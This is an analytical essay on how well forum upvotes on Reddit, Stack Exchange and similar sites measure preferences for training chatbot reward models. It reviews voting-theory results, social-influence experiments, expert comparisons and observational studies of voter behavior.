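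These mistakes are useful, because they make the results depend partly on how strongly people feel. But the information is incomplete. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which a small minority gets a benefit of 1 from one response and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a tiny benefit from every response except that one. With groups of the right sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, so no method can identify the response with the highest average benefit. If each user makes one comparison, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below

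(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. For the Borda count, and so for RLHF without a penalty for straying from the original chatbot, the distortion is at most the square of this, or about 6.4.

A limit on how far the chatbot can move makes the worst case much worse. Suppose most users love response c, get a small benefit from a and get none from b, while a tiny minority loves only b. If nearly all comparisons involve c, then b can win slightly more often against c than a does, because the minority prefers b to c. So b gets a higher reward than a, although a is far better on average. This is harmless if the chatbot can switch to c. But if the original chatbot almost never produced c, the limit leaves only a and b as options, and training favors b. In such cases distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it may have no bound if the two responses in a pair aren't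 drawn independently.

Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It looks for a chatbot whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other chatbot within the limit, and it does so without assigning rewards. Its distortion matches the best possible guarantee, about 2.5 for β = 5, however the developer chooses the pairs.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, is more favorable to RLHF. It finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the training responses have the same distribution as the original chatbot's outputs. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is a good reason not to treat the exponential case as typical. Forum data may be further from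 the favorable case than most preference data, because people wrote the answers and a chatbot may write quite differently.

The guarantees of Gölz and colleagues and the Borda theorem don't establish how well net-score labels serve readers, because all of these results assume individuals comparing two responses. Reducing thousands of votes to one label discards the win rates that carry information about intensity. When more readers see one answer than another, the loss has no upper limit. Suppose readers upvote anything that is at all useful to them. An answer worth 0.01 to each of 10,000 readers then outscores an answer that would be worth 1 to each of them but that only 100 have seen. A chatbot that gave everyone the higher-scoring answer would deliver a hundredth of the possible benefit, and that fraction approaches zero as the higher-scoring answer becomes less useful.

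## Experiments on social influence and independent judgment

Forum readers usually see an item's score before they vote, and it may influence them. The theory so far leaves out this influence and treats each vote as the voter's own opinion. A post with a high score may keep collecting upvotes because people follow the crowd or because the post is good, and ordinary voting records can look the same in both cases.

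Experiments can separate social influence from independent judgment. Some researchers changed the votes that readers saw and measured how the score changed. Others asked people who couldn't see any votes to compare items, then checked whether they preferred the items with higher scores.

### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how much a single early vote matters. Their experiment ran for five months on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. They randomly gave each comment one extra upvote, one extra downvote or neither, so the three groups of comments should have been equally good on average.

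The next person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. These comments ended up with scores 25% higher, on average, than the comments left alone. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a mean score of 1.9 on the site, so 25% is about half a point for an average comment. But the early upvote made a comment 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, which was unusual on that site.

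A gain of 25% matters most when two scores are close. In the earlier thread with answers at 41, 12 and 11, it would raise the score of 11 to about 14, and a developer would then label that answer "preferred" over the one at 12. The answer at 41 would still be far ahead.

Early downvotes made later viewers more likely to downvote a comment, but even more likely to upvote it, and the final scores were about the same as if nobody had interfered. Aral calls this a correction. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if people on the site were generally positive, and asked whether that was specific to this site.

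The effect also depended on the topic. Upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, general news or "fun". The IT result offers only limited reassurance to a developer who trains on programming answers, because each topic had only part of the sample and a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Nobody has explained the pattern, though the economist Matthew Jackson wondered whether it depended on how subjective or emotional a topic is.

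An extra upvote can raise a score by leading more people to vote or by increasing the share of votes that are upvotes. Suppose 100 people see a comment, 10% of them vote, and 80% of the votes are upvotes, for a score of +6. If 11% vote instead, the expected score is +6.6. If 10% vote but 84% of the votes are upvotes, it is +6.8. If both changes happen, it is about +7.5, a gain of about 25%.

Those numbers are invented, but Muchnik and colleagues found both effects. They had watched the same users vote, or decline to vote, many times. Taylor explains in a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the extra votes led more people to vote but apparently didn't attract a different type of person. The share of upvotes did change within groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from people voting differently than they otherwise would have. Higher turnout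 also helps explain why the downvoted comments recovered, because the extra downvote brought in more voters too, and people on this site tended to upvote.

A changed vote may still be sincere, since someone who sees that others liked a comment may read it more generously and like it more. But a chatbot's users see its answers without a score, so a reward model should ideally learn what people like when no score is shown.

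Deleting suspicious votes doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Aral points out in MIT Sloan Management Review, a fake rating has already influenced honest ones by the time a site removes it. Preventing that influence may work better. In 2013 Reddit began letting moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time to discourage bandwagon voting. But if a forum still sorts those comments by score, readers can guess from a comment's position that others liked it.

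### Random votes on Reddit

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger describe a similar experiment on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, one program picked the newest post every two minutes, and another picked the newest comment in a thread that was gaining popularity. Each item had an equal chance of getting an upvote, a downvote or nothing. The programs recorded the scores four days later, and Glenski and Weninger subtracted the programs' own votes. The table compares their results with those from the unnamed news site.

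| | Final score after an extra upvote | Final score after an extra downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | 25% higher | No significant change |
| Reddit posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | No significant change in the average | 37% lower |

According to Glenski and Weninger, the news site ranked comments by recency, so an extra vote changed the score that readers saw but not the comment's position. On Reddit, the score affects the order, so an extra vote can also change how many people see the comment. Glenski and Weninger think that greater visibility explains most of the gain in post scores. They also suggest that in a long thread, one downvote may push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit showed by default, so few readers would see it and correct its score.

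The result for comments is less trustworthy than the result for posts. If every item had an equal chance of each treatment, the three groups should differ in size by a few hundred at most. The 93,019 posts split almost evenly, but 35,704 comments got an upvote, 31,830 got a downvote and 28,952 got neither. The total number of comments is also given as 128,316 in the paper's introduction but 96,486 in its methods section. Some comments may have dropped out, perhaps at a higher rate in one group than in another. If so, the comments in each group may not have been equally good to begin with.

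The extra upvote had an uneven effect, which the averages don't show. At least half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never received a vote. The extra upvote made the most difference near the top of the score range, where it raised a post's chance of reaching 2,000 points by 24.6%. Its effect also varied by forum and was significant in 22% of the 500 forums compared.

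Neither experiment shows exactly how often social influence reverses a preference label, because both measured the effect of one vote, whereas a real score includes the influence of every earlier vote.

### Eight versions of a music chart

To measure the cumulative effect of that influence, researchers need to run a site several times from the beginning. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with MusicLab in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted.

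Salganik and colleagues showed one group of participants only the names of the bands and songs. They divided everyone else at random among eight "worlds", where participants could also see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts in each world started at zero.

A song's share of downloads varied more across the eight worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts, which suggests that the counts reflected more than what people liked. Popular songs were also further ahead in all eight worlds than in that group. The best songs, as measured by downloads in the group without counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

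Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, every participant saw the songs in a random arrangement, so differences in position can't explain the result. The second time, participants who could see the download counts saw the songs ranked from most to least downloaded. The songs' popularity became more unequal and less predictable. Forums that sort by score are closer to the second version.

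Stoddard cites a later analysis by Krumme and colleagues, who found that the counts affected which songs people listened to but not how likely they were to download a song once they had heard it. If forums worked the same way, dividing the net score by the number of people who read an item would remove the effect of social influence. The experiment on the news site suggests that some of the effect would remain, because the extra votes there changed how people voted as well as whether they voted.

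In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the chart so unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Unlike forum users, MusicLab participants couldn't vote a song down, so an undeserved lead was harder to correct. But they could take part only once and couldn't discuss the songs with others, which could have weakened social influence. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention also play a role.

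### Judging Reddit images without the scores

MusicLab's researchers could compare the charts with the choices of a group that saw no counts. Reddit has no such group, so Glenski and colleagues created a substitute in 2017 with GuessTheKarma, the image game described earlier. Each round showed two images from the same forum, with their titles but without their scores. Players said which image they preferred and guessed which one had done better on Reddit. The guessing was mainly meant to make the game fun. Over about a week, 2,660 people made 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

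The majority preferred the higher-scoring image in 68% of pairs (with a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points), compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When one image was in the top 5% of its forum and the other was in the bottom half, the figure was nearly 90%. But Glenski and colleagues found that differences among images in the top quarter were not meaningful.

This supports dropping pairs whose scores are too close. Glenski and colleagues measured closeness by each image's rank within its forum, which avoids the problem described earlier that more traffic produces larger leads.

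GuessTheKarma also allows a rough version of the test proposed earlier of whether net scores predict people's choices better than view counts do. Many of the images were hosted on Imgur, which publishes view counts. The majority chose the image with more Imgur views in 64.7% of pairs, compared with 68% for the image with the higher net score. In 345 of the 400 pairs, the same image had both more views and the higher score. In the other 55, the net score therefore matched the majority choice in about 34 pairs and the view count in about 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the data don't establish that votes contained more information about preference than views did. However, the view counts are partly a result of the votes, because images with high scores get more visitors.

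The 68% figure depends on which pairs the players saw, and could have been much higher or lower with a different mix. Every pair included at least one image from the top quarter of its forum, because test players had complained that pairs of low-scoring images were too hard. Most pairs were fairly close in score. Few matched a high-scoring image with a low-scoring one, so the figure of nearly 90% for those pairs is based on little data, and Glenski and colleagues warn that it might not hold in a larger sample.

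The players were also different people from the original voters. Many came from a forum about web games, and they judged images posted months or years earlier, between 2008 and 2015. Glenski and colleagues doubt that tastes in cat and dog pictures had changed much, but think tastes might have changed on r/CrappyDesign, a forum for bad design. They also point out that people may have played the game only because Reddit scores are a middling guide to preference. If the higher-scoring image had always been obvious, or impossible to guess, people might not have bothered to play.

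Social influence is therefore only one possible reason for the mismatch. A small experiment that Aral describes in MIT Sloan Management Review presents the same difficulty. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang asked 66 students to rate a music CD, and the ratings formed a bell curve around the middle of the scale. On Amazon, five stars was by far the most common rating for the same CD. Hu and colleagues concluded that people who buy a CD are already inclined to like it. Aral suspects that Amazon's reviewers were also influenced by earlier ratings, which the students hadn't seen. Both explanations fit the results and could apply to Reddit.

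Scores from smaller forums matched the majority's choice more often than scores from larger ones, which suggests that position and social influence did play a part. Posts on a small forum have less competition, so good ones are less likely to go unseen. But the game used only eight forums, and Glenski and colleagues caution against reading much into the pattern.

### Why majorities and individuals give different figures

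The 68% figure is for majorities. An individual player's preference matched the Reddit score only 54.0% of the time. The two figures come from the same judgments and can both be correct, because a majority verdict leaves out the players who disagreed with it.

Suppose players split 60–40 on every pair, and the higher score matches the majority in 68% of pairs. In those pairs, 60% of players agree with the score. In the other 32%, only 40% do. The share of individual choices that match the score is

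0.68 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.536

or about 54%. If every pair split 70–30 instead, the same 68% would give an individual figure of about 57%.

When people are this divided, even a score that always ranked the majority's choice higher would miss many individual choices. With 60–40 splits, it would match only 60% of them, so the 54% should be compared with a ceiling well below 100%.

Which figure a developer should use depends on what "preference" means. The majority figure estimates how often a net score picks the winner of a pairwise majority, while the individual figure estimates how often a single user would agree with the label. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend the individual figure for matters of taste. In their example, 60% of people would label each item positive, and a model labels everything positive. A random person agrees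 with the model 60% of the time. But if the model is compared with a large panel's majority vote on each item, its accuracy approaches 100%, and the result no longer reflects the 40% who disagree.

The players seem to have known that Reddit voters' tastes differed from their own. Their guesses about which image had scored higher were right 60.6% of the time, more often than their own preferences matched the score. Frequent Reddit users guessed no better than people who didn't use the site.

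### How many people a Reddit score is worth

A percentage doesn't make it easy to judge whether a signal is useful. If people disagree a lot, 57% may be close to the best anyone could do. Resnick and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a signal with a small poll. They define a signal's rater equivalence as the number of people whose combined judgments would predict another person's judgment equally well. They applied this to the GuessTheKarma data in roughly the following way:

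1. Hold back one player's choice on each pair of images.
2. Pick a few other players at random and turn their choices into a probability that the held-back player preferred the left image.
3. Score that prediction with the same loss that developers use to train reward models.
4. Repeat this for panels of different sizes. Larger panels generally make better predictions.
5. Score the predictions based on Reddit's votes in the same way, and find the panel size that does equally well.

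The net scores of two images were as informative about which one a person prefers as a poll of 2.39 people, which means asking three people about 39% of the pairs and two people about the rest. This was true even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

The calculation depends on how the panel's choices become a probability. The simplest method uses the share of the panel that chose each image. A one-person panel then always gives a prediction of 100%, and the loss is enormous when that prediction is wrong. This method requires 11.41 people to match Reddit. The figure of 2.39 comes from a method that uses other pairs to estimate how often the next player agrees with a given set of choices. If the next player usually chooses the left image 60% of the time when the panel favors it two to one, the method predicts 60%. Resnick and colleagues prove that, with enough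 data, no other way of combining the choices does better on this loss. The 11.41 mostly reflects bad predictions from the panel, so 2.39 is the fairer comparison.

Resnick and colleagues also converted Reddit's votes into probabilities, predicting a 57.8% chance that a player preferred the left image if it had the higher score and a 42.8% chance otherwise. On average, the higher-scoring image therefore had about a 57.5% chance of being preferred. This is somewhat above the 54.0% in the original paper, perhaps because the two papers averaged the judgments differently. The improvement over guessing is small in either case. Predicting 50% for every pair gives a loss of about 0.693, and a correct prediction of 57.5% lowers this only to about 0.682.

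A rater equivalence of 2.39 is low, because a poll of three people is a poor way to find out what the public prefers. If a thousand people had each compared the two images, the result would have left little doubt about which one most people preferred. But Reddit's thousands of voters judged each image separately, after seeing its score, and different people saw different images. The votes are therefore less useful to a developer than their number suggests. Three paid annotators could provide as much information about a pair of images, though comparing two long answers well takes far more time than glancing at two pictures.

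### Experts and upvoted answers

Developers train chatbots on text, so comparing written answers is more relevant than comparing images. Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) to compare answers from r/explainlikeimfive, a forum for simple explanations, and r/AskHistorians. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

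In some pairs, both answers came from Reddit users and one had many more upvotes than the other. The experts chose the more upvoted answer 62.4% of the time, averaged over the seven fields.

| Field | Experts | Chose the more upvoted answer |
|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 80% |
| Biology | 3 | 76.7% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 70% |
| Economics | 2 | 60% |
| Law | 1 | 60% |
| Physics | 2 | 50% |
| Technology and computer science | 1 | 40% |

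The range is wide, but it comes from only 65 such pairs, ten in each field except history, which had five. The figure for technology means that one person chose the more upvoted answer four times out of ten. Ten choices are too few to show that votes on programming answers do worse than chance. With 65 pairs, the average has a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction, so it is only barely distinguishable from a coin toss.

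These percentages count individual judgments (the biology figure is 23 out of 30), so they are comparable to GuessTheKarma's individual figures of 54% to 57.5%, not its 68% for majorities. Votes matched individual judgments slightly more often for answers than for images. But Xu and colleagues deliberately paired answers that had many upvotes with answers that had fewer, while most of the image pairs were close in score.

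Where several experts judged the same pair, they agreed with one another about 80% of the time, so another expert's opinion was a much better guide than the votes, at 62.4%. Picking the longer answer matched the experts' choices 68% of the time. Both the 80% and 68% figures also include pairs in which GPT-3 had written one of the answers, so the comparison with the votes isn't exact. Still, a developer who wants to show that votes measure quality would need them to match experts' choices more often than answer length does.

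Experts may also want something different from an answer than Reddit's readers do. Xu and colleagues analyzed the reasons given for choosing between human and GPT-3 answers. Experts cared more about factual accuracy and completeness than did the non-experts in another study, who paid more attention to whether an answer was short and specific. Both groups most often chose based on how easy an answer was to follow. A reader of r/explainlikeimfive who upvotes a clear but incomplete answer may be expressing a real preference, even if a biologist would choose a different answer. Disagreement with experts is therefore stronger evidence that votes mismeasure quality than that they mismeasure what readers like.

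### Stoddard's more favorable estimate

Stoddard reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2015, using two weeks of data from Reddit and Hacker News, a similar site for technology news. He found a surprisingly strong relationship between an article's popularity and its quality, and concluded that the most popular articles on each site were probably the best. Three years later, he was one of the researchers behind GuessTheKarma.

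His estimate of quality came from the votes themselves. In its basic form, his model assumes that the number of votes an article can expect in ten minutes is

exp(p + q)

where p depends on the article's position on the page and q is its quality. Suppose the top position attracts three times as many votes as the tenth. An article that gets 20 votes in tenth place would then have got about 60 at the top, so the model rates it above an article that got 50 there.

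This, along with the adjustments for age and displayed score, removes some of the effects of exposure and social influence. But the remaining votes still come from people who chose to vote, so turnout counts as part of quality. GuessTheKarma's players had to judge whichever images the game assigned them, so their choices could disagree with the votes for reasons Stoddard's model can't detect.

Stoddard tested the model on MusicLab, where it recovered the songs' quality from downloads in the worlds that displayed download counts. This is good evidence that the method can correct for position and visible popularity. But the test measured "true" quality by the number of downloads in the group without counts, and those participants also chose which songs to try and which to download. The test doesn't show how well the model would predict people's choices if they had to compare two songs.

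For Reddit and Hacker News, Stoddard had no independent measure of quality to test against. Glenski and colleagues later wrote that without one, it isn't clear how well such a model must fit to show that votes are informative about preferences. They also noted that his favorable result applied to items that had received at least a few votes. A good post that nobody noticed therefore wouldn't count against it.

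The two studies also differed in that Stoddard looked at the relationship between score and quality as a whole, while most of GuessTheKarma's pairs were close together, as many preference pairs from a single thread are likely to be. The relationship can be strong across a whole site even if posts with similar scores are in near-random order. Suppose the scores of 100 posts put each one within 20 places of its rank by quality. The relationship would be very strong, and the top post would always be better than the bottom one. But if a developer compared the posts in 30th and 35th place, a preference label based on their scores could easily be wrong.

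## What observation of live platforms shows

Outside researchers can rarely run experiments on a working forum, but they can download years of its votes. They have used these records to estimate how much of a score comes from exposure, who casts the votes, and what kinds of writing voters reward. The main difficulty is that forums put high-scoring items at the top, so a top item may get more votes because more people see it or because it is better.

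### Starting on the first page

Stoddard compared similar stories that started in different positions on Hacker News, which lists 30 stories per page and lets readers upvote stories but not downvote them. He looked only at stories that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Whether such a story started on the first page depended mostly on how strong the competition was at that moment. Stories that started there finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page and 4 for those that started on the third. The gap remained after he adjusted for the day and time of submission.

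*Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) reports a year of Reddit activity by 309 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The volunteers were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. The top post is probably better, so this difference alone doesn't prove much about exposure. But they were also much less likely to open the 26th post than the 25th, which was the last on Reddit's first page by default. Neighboring posts should be about equally good on average, so the page break probably caused most of that drop.

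Stoddard could work out each post's position because everyone who visited a given Reddit forum saw nearly the same list. Reddit's new "For You" tab will make that harder, because two users can see the same post at very different positions.

### Links that failed the first time

Reposts offer another comparison because the content is the same each time. In 2013 Gilbert found that Reddit users had overlooked 52% of the most popular links on their first submission, according to *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site. Stoddard adds that a picture may get no upvotes on its first submission and thousands on its second or third. A developer who collected scores from only the first submission would have recorded many of these links as failures.

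Luck and timing may not explain all of the difference. People often repost a link with a new title or to a different forum, and Stoddard cites research which found that the wording of a title has a large effect on popularity. Gilbert's figure also covers only links that eventually succeeded, so it doesn't count good links that nobody ever reposted.

Stoddard's own analysis of reposts is more favorable to Reddit. He found that users submit an article more often if it is popular elsewhere on the web, and each submission gives it another chance to gain votes. Reddit may therefore surface most good articles eventually, even though any single submission's score is unreliable. Developers build most preference pairs from comments and answers, which probably get fewer second chances.

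### Position and early votes on Stack Exchange

In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) studied how Stack Exchange users choose which answer to vote for, using 23 million votes from 250 communities between 2009 and 2014. They recorded the position, length, age and score of the available answers just before each vote, along with the answerers' reputations, and modeled which answer the voter chose. The two best predictors were an answer's position on the page and its word share (its fraction of all the words in the answers to that question).

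Burghardt and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that voters favor higher-placed answers only because good answers tend to rise to the top. Position and word share mattered more when a question had more answers, as we would expect if voters stop reading everything and rely on shortcuts. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although acceptance doesn't change the text.

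The evidence from acceptance is the stronger of the two. A ranking of ten answers may rest on more votes than a ranking of two, which would make position a better guide to quality as answers accumulate. People who vote late may also differ from people who vote early, which could weaken both arguments. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they can't completely separate the use of shortcuts from the quality of the answers.

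Once the statistical model accounted for word share, the number of words in an answer had a slightly negative effect on votes, so voters don't seem to like long answers for their own sake. They may just notice answers that fill more of the screen. A reward model scores each answer on its own, so training it on these votes could turn an effect of page layout into a general preference for length.

Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to remove the effect of quality with an instrumental variable, a method economists often use when they can't run an experiment. They needed a variable that changes an answer's early score and position but has no other influence on its later votes, and they chose how soon the answer appeared after the question.

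If Ann answers a question within ten minutes and Bob answers a day later, Ann's answer can collect votes for about a day before Bob's exists, even if the two are equally good. Dev and colleagues used each answer's timing to predict its early score and position, adjusting for the author's past success. They then measured how well these predictions, rather than the actual early score and position, explained the later votes. If timing is unrelated to quality, any connection they find can't be due to quality.

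The table shows the estimates for three sites, where "early" means before the answers to a question had received 5% of their eventual votes. A larger number means a stronger estimated effect on later votes.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrument | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
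| Super User (computing) | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression overstates the effect of early votes on later ones because a good answer attracts both. Using an instrumental variable cut the estimates by about half, but they stayed well above zero on all three sites. That fits the experiments in which a single random upvote led to more upvotes.

The method fails if early answers are better than late ones, which nobody can rule out with these data. Burghardt and colleagues cite evidence that early answers on Stack Overflow come from users with higher reputations. The adjustment for past success should remove some of that difference, but perhaps not all.

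The position estimates need more caution. Dev and colleagues number positions from 1 at the top of the page. If they used those numbers unchanged, a positive estimate would mean that answers further down later gained more votes, perhaps because questions with many answers attract many voters. They interpret the estimates as an advantage for answers near the top, which would be correct if they reversed the numbering first.

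Dev and colleagues also found that the author's status affects votes. Stack Exchange shows each user's reputation and badges beside their answers. They used the popularity of the questions a user had previously answered as an instrumental variable, and estimated that gold badges, the rarest kind, substantially raise an answer's score, while reputation has only a small effect. The effect of gold badges was twice as large on the English site as on the mathematics site, perhaps because people can check a proof more objectively than advice about usage. Developers normally give a reward model only the text, so it may learn to favor badge holders' writing style even though some of their votes came from the badge.

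### Who casts the votes

About half of the 309 Reddit volunteers voted in less than 1% of their recorded actions. People who used the site more cast more votes, but they were barely more likely to vote in any given action. Votes can therefore be very unevenly distributed even if everyone is equally willing to vote. Suppose two people each vote in 1% of their actions. One performs 50,000 actions in a year and casts 500 votes, while the other performs 500 and casts 5. The first person has a hundred times as much influence on scores across the site.

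He et al. also think that the most active users have the greatest influence on what appears on social media. They tested Cura, their system for predicting individual users' votes, on a public dataset of Reddit votes. The Reddit score predicted these votes correctly 65.9% of the time. Cura's model, which also used the post's content and the identities of the people who had upvoted it, was right 82% of the time. Both figures are hard to judge alone, because always predicting an upvote would work well if most of the votes were upvotes. But the gap suggests that the public total leaves out a lot of information about individual tastes.

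Voting on Reddit is anonymous, so researchers usually get individual voting records from people who agree to share them, and these people may not be typical. Glenski and colleagues recruited volunteers through posts on Reddit, which frequent users are more likely to see, so the general public may vote even less often than the volunteers did. People who are willing to share their votes may also have different interests from people who aren't. The extension recorded nothing while a volunteer was logged out or browsing privately, and with only 309 volunteers, a few very active ones could dominate the totals. Glenski and colleagues therefore used the data to study how people vote, but not what they vote for.

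The share of posts that receive votes also varies between sites. Most Reddit comments in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* never received a vote, whereas Burghardt and colleagues found that 78% of answers in Stack Exchange's technical communities and 86% in its non-technical ones did. But about 10% of Stack Exchange questions had no answers and 42% had only one, so roughly half could not produce a preference pair.

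These figures predate Stack Overflow's free votes for newcomers. Burghardt and colleagues found that voters relied less on shortcuts than people accepting an answer to their own question. They suggest this is because voters had to earn reputation first and so may have been more expert. If they are right, votes from newcomers may depend more on an answer's position and less on its content. Whether this lowers the quality of the totals depends on how many votes come from newcomers.

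### Voting without opening the post

Glenski and colleagues also found that the volunteers rated 73% of the posts they voted on (30,421 of 41,540) without first opening the content or the comments. Almost a third of voters looked first less than 20% of the time, and only about 17% did so at least 80% of the time. Frequent voters were no more likely than others to vote without looking first.

The extension could record only clicks, and some volunteers may have read an article elsewhere or seen enough of a picture in the list to form an opinion. But many votes must have been judgments of the headline, so a developer who pairs the scores with full articles would train a reward model on text that many voters hadn't read.

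This is less of a problem for comments, because their text appears next to the voting arrows. The volunteers cast about four and a half times as many votes on comments as on posts. Comments are therefore a better source for a developer who wants votes based on the text, although a voter can still judge a comment without reading the one it will later be paired with.

### Votes that respond to the ranking

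Some people vote because they think an item is ranked wrongly. Dev and colleagues summarize a 2014 study of Amazon product reviews by Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims, who found that a review got more votes when its position didn't match its quality. The votes also became more positive or more negative as the mismatch grew. Presumably readers upvoted reviews that ranked too low and downvoted those that ranked too high.

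If forum users vote to correct rankings they disagree with, the order of two scores may be more trustworthy than the gap between them. Suppose nearly everyone prefers answer A to answer B, but B leads by 10 because of early votes. Readers upvote A until it overtakes B and then stop, so A finishes 1 point ahead. A developer would correctly label A "preferred", but might discard the pair because the scores are so close. Herding has the opposite effect, because voters add to an existing lead instead of correcting it. Both probably happen, and a developer can't tell from the final scores which had more influence.

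### What voters reward

Voters often upvote opinions they share, even when a forum asks them not to. The rules of r/unpopularopinion encourage people to upvote unpopular opinions and downvote popular ones. According to *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), many users upvote what they agree with, as they do elsewhere on Reddit, so the top posts tend to express fairly popular opinions. Some users didn't know the rule, because the reminder didn't appear on Reddit's redesigned website or in its mobile app. One user knew the rule but still didn't downvote popular opinions. An upvote on this forum could therefore mean "I agree" or "this is truly unpopular", depending on the voter and possibly on which version of Reddit they used.

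In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) looked for qualities that upvoted comments share. They took 16,000 comments from 80 forums, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all scoring in the top 5% of their forum. They asked GPT-4o for up to three keywords to explain why each comment might have been so popular. It labeled 48% of the comments "relatable" and 42% humorous. In 2022, humor appeared in the results for every forum except r/legaladvice. "Helpful" was less widespread, appearing in 20 to 60 of the forums each year.

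The keywords are plausible, but they don't prove that humor or relatability attracts votes, because GPT-4o labeled only highly upvoted comments. Comments with low scores might be just as funny. Two people who checked a sample thought 77% of the labels fit, and they disagreed most often about "relatable".

In another part of the study, Goyal and colleagues compared high-scoring comments with low-scoring ones, using existing models to measure how supportive, agreeable and polite each comment was. Among forums with statistically significant results, kinder comments were less likely to score high in 76% of forums in 2016 and 82% in 2022. Yet in an earlier survey they cite, kindness was the quality Reddit moderators most often wanted to encourage. Moderators may want something different from voters, or people may upvote a good joke while believing that kindness matters more. Either way, a developer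 who trains a reward model on votes can't assume it will learn the values that a community's moderators endorse.

A larger study, *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026), analyzed 11 million posts, rather than comments, from 100 forums and adjusted for the author's history, the time of posting and the forum. Posts that invited a broad discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. That would raise a 10% chance of a high score to about 14%. Clearly written posts also did better, while posts full of questions, toxic language or tentative wording did worse. Newcomers had about 6% lower odds of a high score than established users.

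These estimates would be wrong if something the researchers didn't measure affected both the wording and the score. For example, people may write more tentatively about obscure subjects, which fewer readers care about. But if voters do penalize tentative wording, a reward model trained on their votes could give higher rewards to confident answers even when the evidence is uncertain.

### Which comments Reddit's AI selects

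Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, finds relevant threads and combines some of their comments into a single response. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) tested whether it favors comments that were already prominent. They wrote 10,000 queries based on real posts from 20 advice forums, submitted each to Reddit Answers three times, and compared the comments it used with others in the same threads.

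| | Comments that Reddit Answers used | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank by score within the thread | 91st percentile | 45th percentile |
| Median delay after the post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Replies directly to the post | 92% | 53% |
| Score of zero or less | 0.53% | 5.1% |

The first two rows use comments that Reddit Answers passed over as the comparison group, and the last two use all comments. Score was the strongest predictor of selection in the main model, even after adjustment for a comment's age, length and place in the thread. The system may use scores directly, or it may look for comments that answer the question well, which readers may have upvoted for the same reason. Either way, the early votes that shaped the scores evidently help to predict what the AI's readers see.

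This could also affect future scores. Comments that are already ahead may gain more votes if readers follow the links in a response and vote, but the threads may collect fewer votes if readers leave after reading the response. Goyal and colleagues did not measure either effect.

The comparison within threads also casts doubt on the finding that upvoted comments are "relatable". In these advice threads, comments with more personal experience and feeling tended to score lower, and more formal comments tended to score higher. Advice forums may reward different qualities from forums about games or television. But without low-scoring comments for comparison, it is easy to mistake a common quality for one that voters reward. Toxic language was associated with slightly higher scores for comments in these threads, but with slightly lower odds of a high score for posts in *The Language of Approval*.

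### Votes cast by AI agents

On Reddit, the average number of upvotes grows roughly in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, it grows more slowly. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* rules out several explanations for the difference. Downvotes are too rare to matter. Timing doesn't explain it, since a typical post gets 99.4% of its three-day total of upvotes and 98.3% of its three-day total of comments within the first day. Disagreement doesn't explain it either, because upvotes grow slowly even in discussions where the agents mostly agree.

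The agents' upvotes were more closely correlated with the author's karma, a running total of approval from other agents, than with the size of the discussion. This resembles the effect of gold badges on Stack Exchange, though a correlation can't show whether agents reward status or high-karma authors write better posts. Even among authors with similar karma, upvotes grew more slowly than discussions. The paper gives two very different sample sizes for this test, 1,567,539 posts in the text and 708,822 in a table, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

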